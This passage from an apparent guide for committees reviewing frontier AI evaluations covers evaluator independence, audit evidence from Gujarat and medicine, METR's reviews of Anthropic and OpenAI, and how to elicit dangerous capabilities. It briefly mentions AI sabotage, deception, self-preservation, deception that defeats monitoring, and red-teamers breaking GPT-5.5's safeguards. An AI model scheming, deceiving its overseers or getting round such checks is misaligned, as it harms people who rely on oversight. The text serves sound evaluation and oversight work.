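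A paid outside firm has a reputation to protect beyond one company, as do its staff in their careers, and it may have tested several developers' models. But it usually sees less than an employee would, and it has to consider whether the developer will hire it again. Outside evaluators also work without uniform rules, which leaves them in what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

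Outside funding frees an evaluator from relying on the company's fee, but other sources of pressure remain. The company can still refuse access to its next unreleased model, and donors have their own interests. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many leading evaluation organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between the two.

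Companies can also pool money to pay for inspections. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a worker, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. Because the association also insured the boilers, a careless inspection could cost it money. An AI evaluator that is paid the same fee whether it is right or wrong doesn't have this incentive to be careful.

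A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees and may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that companies don't. An international network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, works on evaluation methods (NAAIMES, 2026). But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, and ministers can change an institute's priorities or budget. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and speed.

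An evaluator's distance from the team that built the model is a poor measure of the evaluation's quality by itself. An internal evaluator with a secure job and full access could be freer to report bad results than a small outside firm whose only client is the company.

### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that can change a model. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance (SR 26-2), the people who provide it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

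An evaluator needs independence from the builders, the skill to find faults, and enough standing to get them acted on. A lawyer from another department may be independent of a coding assistant's builders and senior enough to delay the launch, but unable to see that the test harness was faulty. The builders' best engineer would see the fault at once but may not want to find it. A junior evaluator might find it and report it honestly, but get no reply. A committee can check an evaluator's standing by looking at what happened after they raised concerns. If they have raised 30 in two years and none has changed a model, a test plan or a release date, either the concerns were unsound or the evaluator has too little influence.

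SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that SR 26-2 replaced, described effective challenge as a combination of incentives, competence and influence. It generally called for validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. The validation section of the new guidance has no such default. In that section, the supervisors say quality depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

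The change is smaller than that phrase suggests. The 2011 guidance also treated independence as a means to good incentives, to be judged by what validators did and achieved. It let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically. The supervisors kept independence in the 2026 definition of effective challenge, but they dropped a clear default that a bank would have had to explain departing from.

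There is a good case for judging the evaluation itself, because a committee that looks only at reporting lines can approve weak evaluations and reject good ones. A separate evaluation department may still run the same weak test on every model. Small organisations may not have enough specialists for two teams, and an outsider with a senior title may know less than an engineer on the team that built the model.

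Committees have reason to look at structure because they can check it in advance and without much technical knowledge. They can find out who sets an evaluator's pay in an afternoon, but finding out whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability may take another evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found that incentives of this kind bias findings in management's favour.

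Structure probably deserves more weight for advanced AI than for an ordinary credit model. A bank can compare a model's predictions with the loans that later went unpaid, which will eventually expose a lenient validator. An AI company has no comparable record for rare catastrophes, so a lenient evaluator could keep a good reputation for years. A committee can sensibly require a minimum of separation and then spend most of its time on the quality of the work.

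AI companies can apply these ideas only by analogy, since SR 26-2 isn't binding even on banks and excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The supervisors left these out because they are new and changing fast, but still expect a bank's wider risk management to cover them.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, its standard for independent outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

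Under the AEF-1 standard, the company that provides the model must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Payment can't depend on the results, and the evaluator decides how to test. The evaluator also discloses potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, without specifying what kind of access a particular test requires.

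The standard includes a checklist, which is convenient for a committee, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist leaves large gaps. It covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the provider or its direct competitors, but not someone who left the provider last month or is discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

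Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct because the question did not cover job talks. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of the talks, so METR seems to have been open about them, but another evaluator could complete the same checklist without mentioning such talks.

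On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.
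- Companies should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to talk to the board promptly and without a filter, and to publish after a time-limited review that removes only sensitive material such as trade secrets, private data and security details.
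- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the access that senior employees would have for similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition is wider than the matching clause in AEF-1. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. The letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. Both might still allow a minority shareholding. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Two American heart associations use a stricter rule for medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes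 a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

None of the five conditions requires a company to respond to a finding, let alone act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. In the bank supervisors' terms, the letter gives evaluators independence and access but only part of the standing they need.

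### Independence and access

An independent evaluator with little access to the model may learn less about it than a biased insider. Suppose that, in the invented example, an insider with full access runs the test that catches 80% of severe flaws, and an outsider with limited access runs the one that catches 30%. If the insider explains away half of the alarms raised by real flaws, the committee still learns of 40% of the severe flaws, compared with 30% from the outsider. The outsider would do better only if the insider explained away more than five-eighths of these alarms.

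Using both an insider and an outsider is better than using either alone. If the insider still explains away half of the alarms and the two evaluators' misses are unrelated, the committee hears about 58% of severe flaws. In practice their misses probably overlap, because an ability that is hard to draw out is hard for everyone to draw out. The committee can see how limited the outsider's access was and allow for it, but it cannot count the alarms that the insider explained away.

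Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access, which combine what evaluators can do with the model and what the company tells them about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends requests and reads the model's outputs.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
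- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it to see what abilities emerge.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in capability. AL3 may suit cases where the deployment decision depends on the evaluation results, which are the cases that come before a review committee. Yet evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days instead of weeks. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

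An evaluator with limited access to a model can underestimate or overestimate its dangerous abilities. Active safeguards can hide a dangerous ability, while too little time to rerun tests can lead to an overestimate. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results to draw any conclusion from.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several developers could carry technical knowledge to a competitor, even by accident. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as expiring accounts, secure reading rooms and a single staff member who coordinates the visit.

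Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit provides. The audits they propose cover a whole company, including models it uses only internally, and they expect stricter independence as auditors get deeper access.

| Level | Typical work | Independence expected | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system | Standard disclosure of conflicts | Dangerous abilities that ordinary tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
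| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods between jobs, income from varied sources, disclosed terms | Sloppy safety work and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access | Payment from a source other than the company | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
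| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on software, hardware and staff | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at least $1 million, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and could gain from demand for them, but the paper openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss. A committee reading an AAL-1 report should assume that the auditor took the company's statements largely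 on trust.

### What outside work is for

A company that says outside experts tested its model could mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside work, and each calls for a different kind of independence.

In confirmation, outsiders check the company's own evaluation. They can rerun tests, review whether the tests measure what the company claims, or examine how the company reasons from the results to a conclusion about safety. Each method can miss problems. Rerunning the coding assistant's hacking test would expose a scoring error, but if the test measures puzzle-solving instead of hacking, the new result will be as misleading as the first. A review of the test's design would catch that problem but could miss the scoring error. People who examine only the reasoning depend on documents, which describe how the company meant its safeguards to work.

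To test robustness, outsiders use their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. This work needs the most technical independence, because its value comes from trying things the company didn't think of. If two groups reach the same conclusion by different methods, the committee has more reason to believe it. But outside methods vary in quality, and few people are both skilled at testing models and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biology.

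Supplementation means hiring outside specialists to add skills or staff to the company's own work. If the coding assistant's builders ask a penetration tester to help design their hacking test, the test will probably be better, but it will be no more independent because the builders still control it. The company could nonetheless truthfully say that an outside expert took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Presenting supplementation as independent confirmation could easily have that effect.

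### Questions for the evaluator

The committee should question the evaluator in private, without the team that built the model or the executive who wants to launch it. Both internal and external evaluators should answer these questions.

- Did you come to confirm the company's work, to test the model in your own way, or to help the company with its tests?
- Who wrote the tests, and had anyone on the building team seen them?
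- What did you want to test but couldn't, and who or what prevented it?
- What could the company's own staff see or do that you couldn't?
- Who decides your pay, your promotion or your next contract, and how much of your income comes from this company?
- Could anyone have ended the work early, and did anyone threaten to?
- What changed between your first draft and this report, and who asked for each change?
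- In the past four years, has anyone on your team worked for this company or a competitor, held shares in one, or discussed a job there?
- Did anyone on your team, or at the company, disagree with your conclusions?
- If we ignored a serious finding, could you take it to the board without asking anyone's permission?

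## Does independence change what evaluators find?

Asking about an evaluator's pay and reporting lines is useful only if they affect what the evaluator reports. The best evidence that they do comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence from AI is much more limited and consists mostly of single reviews with nothing to compare them to.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. The auditors came from outside firms, but each plant chose and paid its own. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but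 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
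- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat ones. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

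The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated some readings at those plants too, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

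The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. It didn't end them, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new system. Firms that worked under both systems (there were fifteen in the second year) were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the repeat readings, and the result was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out chance.

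Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Accurate reports seem to have led plants to pollute less where the regulator was likely to act on the reports.

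#### Which part did the work?

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them. Repeat readings would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

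There is some evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonuses and the repeat readings. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That comparison wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The bonuses also can't explain the whole effect of the new system, because auditors were already reporting more pollution at these plants in the first year, before the bonuses began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system became more accurate after someone had recently repeated their readings.

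There is no separate evidence of this kind for random assignment and central payment, the two parts that most directly made auditors independent of the plants. They may have been essential, but anyone who cites the trial as proof that independence works should mention that the auditors also knew someone might check their readings.

Gujarat kept much of the arrangement. In 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and plants now pay a fixed price for the audit. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could shrink over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

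The trial has limits as a guide to AI. Every plant had an outside auditor, so the trial compared two ways of hiring outsiders and provides little evidence on whether outsiders find more than a company's own staff. Pollution is also easier to check than a model's abilities, because a second laboratory can return to the same chimney and measure the same thing. The trial's clearest lesson for a review committee is that an outside firm chosen and paid by the company can be badly unreliable even when it risks expulsion under the rules. A committee could ask a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the coding assistant's tests, without telling the first evaluator which ones. This would expose invented results, but it wouldn't make a weak test stronger.

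### Comparisons without random assignment

Most other evidence compares studies that developers ran or paid for with studies by other people. The results often differ, but so do the methods and the things studied, which can produce different results even when everyone is honest.

#### A model that predicts sepsis

Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals, built a model to warn doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers measured how often the model would give a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A perfect model scores 1 on this measure, and guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but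 the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested Epic's tool, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and they left out warnings that came after a clinician had already acted. Their test was more useful for deciding whether to use the model, because a hospital needs the warning before the doctor has noticed the sepsis.

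A later version of the model allows a second comparison. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both versions on patients at four health systems.

| Version and patients | Epic's own figures | Outside figures |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | | 0.65–0.84 |
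| Second version, same four health systems | 0.83–0.86, at three sites of Epic's | 0.82–0.92 |

For the second version, the outside results were about as good as Epic's own, and better at two of the four health systems. Epic still had a product to sell, so its financial interest alone can't explain the earlier gap. Epic had trained the second version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital adjusted the model to its own past patients.

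Results also depend heavily on where and how a model is tested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a single outside test doesn't necessarily give the true figure.

Outside testers can also adopt a developer's choices. In the 2026 study, the researchers followed Epic's recommendation to disregard some scores from the first hour of a patient's visit, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. They also found that a good overall score can hide a high rate of false alarms. When the model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

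#### Education programmes and drugs

Education researchers can compare several studies of the same programme. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research. Within the same programme, studies that the developer ran or paid for typically found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did.

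Comparing studies of the same programme rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that developers who commission studies have better programmes. Wolf and colleagues also allowed for other differences between the studies, but they couldn't be sure what caused the gap. They found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. Independent researchers usually have to report to a government agency or foundation whatever the result, while a developer can choose not to publish a bad one. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud but not "fraud across the board", because developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best. Developers may also choose schools where the programme is likely to do well, or give teachers more help than an ordinary customer would get. In that case the larger effect would be real, but other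 schools shouldn't expect it.

Medical research has a similar pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on the effects of industry funding in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Studies funded by the makers of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

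On the usual measures of quality, the industry studies were mostly no worse than the others, and they were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppier research doesn't seem to be the reason. Companies may fund trials of products that already look promising, which would make good results more common without any bias. They may also compare a new drug with a weak alternative, or publish only the trials that went well. The review found that conclusions matched the results less often in industry-funded studies, so it helps to read the results before the conclusions.

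A committee can use this evidence without deciding whether anyone was dishonest. If the coding assistant's builders submit three encouraging evaluations, the committee should ask how many they started. Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before they see any results. An AI company could do this privately by giving the committee a list of planned tests before the evaluator runs them.

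### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviews of AI companies rarely show whether an insider would have missed what the reviewers found. The most detailed examples are METR's reviews of sabotage risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These reports estimate how likely the models are to take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

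Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR full and redacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the overall estimate but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. A separate team inside Anthropic also reviewed the report and came to much the same view. Comparing internal and external reviews of the same document is close to what a committee would want, but agreement on one report about a low risk can't show how often the two would differ on a harder case.

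METR also said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It expects checking such answers to become more important. METR could find a gap in Anthropic's reasoning without trusting the company, but in many cases it couldn't confirm that it had all the facts.

In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sent on 11 February and 3 March. It published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. In its review of the February version, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A committee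 reviewing the model before release wouldn't have had that evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help.

METR disagreed more sharply with another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had used survey responses as evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An Anthropic employee could have raised either objection, but METR had already studied the survey problem, so its expertise may have mattered as much as its independence.

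### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025 METR also reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the model after its release, so it first retrained the model itself to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. METR and other outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method but didn't test the model themselves.

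OpenAI would consider only recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, made up of five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11.

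Some of the reviewers' advice changed the tests. They were particularly concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model hadn't beaten experts. METR asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to the retraining data, to give the model a better chance of doing well on this kind of test. Fixing the test would tend to make the model look less dangerous, while adding the training data would tend to make it look more dangerous.

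METR made less progress on how OpenAI decides that a model has reached "High" capability. OpenAI said it makes a holistic judgement and later added that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders could therefore improve the tests without being able to check how OpenAI used the results to reach its decision.

METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the work. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a comparison between the published research paper and an earlier draft. METR made the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed. The request was limited and disclosed, but the edit removed information that would have helped readers see how OpenAI responded to the review.

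The review shows that outsiders can improve an evaluation in a few weeks. It leaves open whether they changed the decision to release the model, and whether OpenAI's own staff would have proposed the same improvements if given time and asked to look for faults.

### Choosing which results to publish

A company can influence the published result even when it doesn't control the people scoring its model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and choose which scores to publish. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

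This selection can raise a score even if no version is better than another. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points above their true level on average. A rival that tested only one version would have no such advantage, although the same users voted on both.

The leaderboard's operators have defended private testing, saying it helps developers learn which version people prefer. They have a point, since some versions will really be better, and if the company releases the version it tested, new votes should gradually remove the effect of luck. The critics also had an interest in the outcome, because several of them worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

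A review committee could be misled in the same way if the company that built the coding assistant commissioned five outside evaluations and submitted only the most favourable one, even if every evaluator was completely independent. Asking the evaluators about their independence wouldn't reveal this. The committee would have to ask the company for every evaluation it had commissioned, including those it had stopped early.

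### No direct test on frontier models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of internal and external evaluators of the most advanced AI models. In such a comparison, both groups would get the same models, access and time, and researchers would record which problems each group reported. Few such models exist, few organisations can test them, and companies have little reason to pay for an experiment that might embarrass them.

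Existing evaluation reports can't easily show whether independence changes what evaluators find, because inside and outside evaluators have different access and often use different tests, and either difference could explain conflicting results. A committee with conflicting reports can narrow down the cause by having both teams run the same small set of tests on the same checkpoint, with the same tools and budget.

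## Did the evaluation test the right system hard enough?

Giving two evaluators the same checkpoint, tools and budget makes their results comparable, but both may still choose a test that is too easy or stop it too soon. The committee can check for this by reviewing the evaluation's design before it looks at any scores, starting with what the evaluator was trying to show.

### The claim

OpenAI divides the claims that evaluators test into three groups, each needing a different setup:

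- A capability claim is about what the model can do, so the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.
- A comparison is about whether one model outperforms another, so the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.
- A safeguard claim is about whether the protections hold, so the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the attacker in question could manage.

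Evaluators can easily test one claim and report another. Suppose the coding assistant's builders run it and its predecessor through the same simple harness, and both break into the same number of test networks. The builders can report that the two models perform alike in that harness, but they haven't tested how the assistant would do for a hacker who spent a month building better tools around it.

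A fixed setup is the right choice for comparing models. METR estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take humans. When METR added tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new setup so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

The difficulty of a test also limits what it can show. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Evaluators following it explain which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model takes a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems that is much easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60% is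 strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

A test can also become too easy to show where a model's ability ends. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI couldn't tell how much harder a task would have to be before the models failed.

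### The harms covered

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them. One of McCaslin and colleagues' examples is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The coding assistant needs several threat models because a criminal could use it to attack other people's systems, it could destroy its user's files by mistake, or an outsider could trick it into leaking the user's passwords. An evaluation in which it tries to break into 20 test networks covers only the first of these threats.

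The committee should ask for a list of every harm the evaluator considered, with the reasons any went untested. Counting the testers is a poor substitute for this list. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compared companies' outside testing. It listed nine organisations for GPT-5, covering areas including biology, hacking, deception and the automation of AI research. It listed only two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both looked for misaligned behaviour such as deception and self-preservation. A committee reviewing Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have needed other evidence on hacking and biology, probably Anthropic's own.

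Even a test on the right subject may not measure the capability that matters. Cooling Tower, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), ends in an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed it, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 could have manipulated the control system if someone else had got it that far.

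The ranges can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they don't yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

### The system tested

A model's name isn't enough to identify what the evaluator tested. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A committee that had only the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated the model.

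Under the STREAM standard, the evaluator identifies every version tested and says whether any was the one deployed. If none was, the evaluator estimates how much the deployed version's abilities differ, for example by giving both versions the same test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic used summaries of outside findings to compare results across snapshots and the final version. This is sensible for a model that is still changing, but it leaves the final check to the company.

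The same checkpoint can also perform differently depending on how someone runs it. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may offer the same model with a shorter context window or less precise weights to save computing. It advises evaluators to check a few early results against published scores and investigate any large gap.

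Safeguards may change after the test too. After AISI's specialists broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The committee should treat updated safeguards as untested until someone has tried to break through them.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

To test what a model can do, the evaluator first has to stop it from refusing. Turning off the filters around the model may not be enough, because developers also train models to refuse. A "helpful-only" version lacks that training. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator such a version of GPT-5, while Google gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro at most access with the filters off.

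Removing safeguards can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without on two chemical and biological tests. It is therefore worth testing both versions and counting how often each refuses.

Next, the evaluator chooses the harness and tools. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool, because a model without such software may do worse than the product people use. The evaluator should give the coding assistant at least the tools its customers will have, and any others an attacker could easily add.

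Long tasks can exceed the model's limited context window, so McFadyen and colleagues used a method called compaction. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The model could then continue without losing track of what it had already tried. The harness used compaction in the tests where GPT-5.5 did better on long runs.

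The evaluator then adjusts the prompts and settings. Doing this on the tasks used for the final score can make the model look better than it is, because the prompts may end up suited to those particular tasks. The International Network suggests splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the setup, and 20–30% for the final score. The coding assistant's evaluator needs more than 20 test networks, because 20 would leave only about four for the final score, and a single lucky success would change that score by 25 percentage points.

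#### Retries

A real attacker can try again after failing, so a test that allows one attempt may underestimate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. Across five benchmarks, this raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first submission.

Retries helped more on some benchmarks when the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, retries raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Whether an evaluation should include this feedback depends on the threat model. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not know for weeks.

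OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. If the coding assistant breaks into a network in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average. Twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Against a real network the chance may be lower, because defenders could notice the first few failures.

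#### The token budget

Evaluators often limit how many tokens a run can use. The total usually includes the text the model rereads at each step, so a long task can use millions of tokens while producing far less new text.

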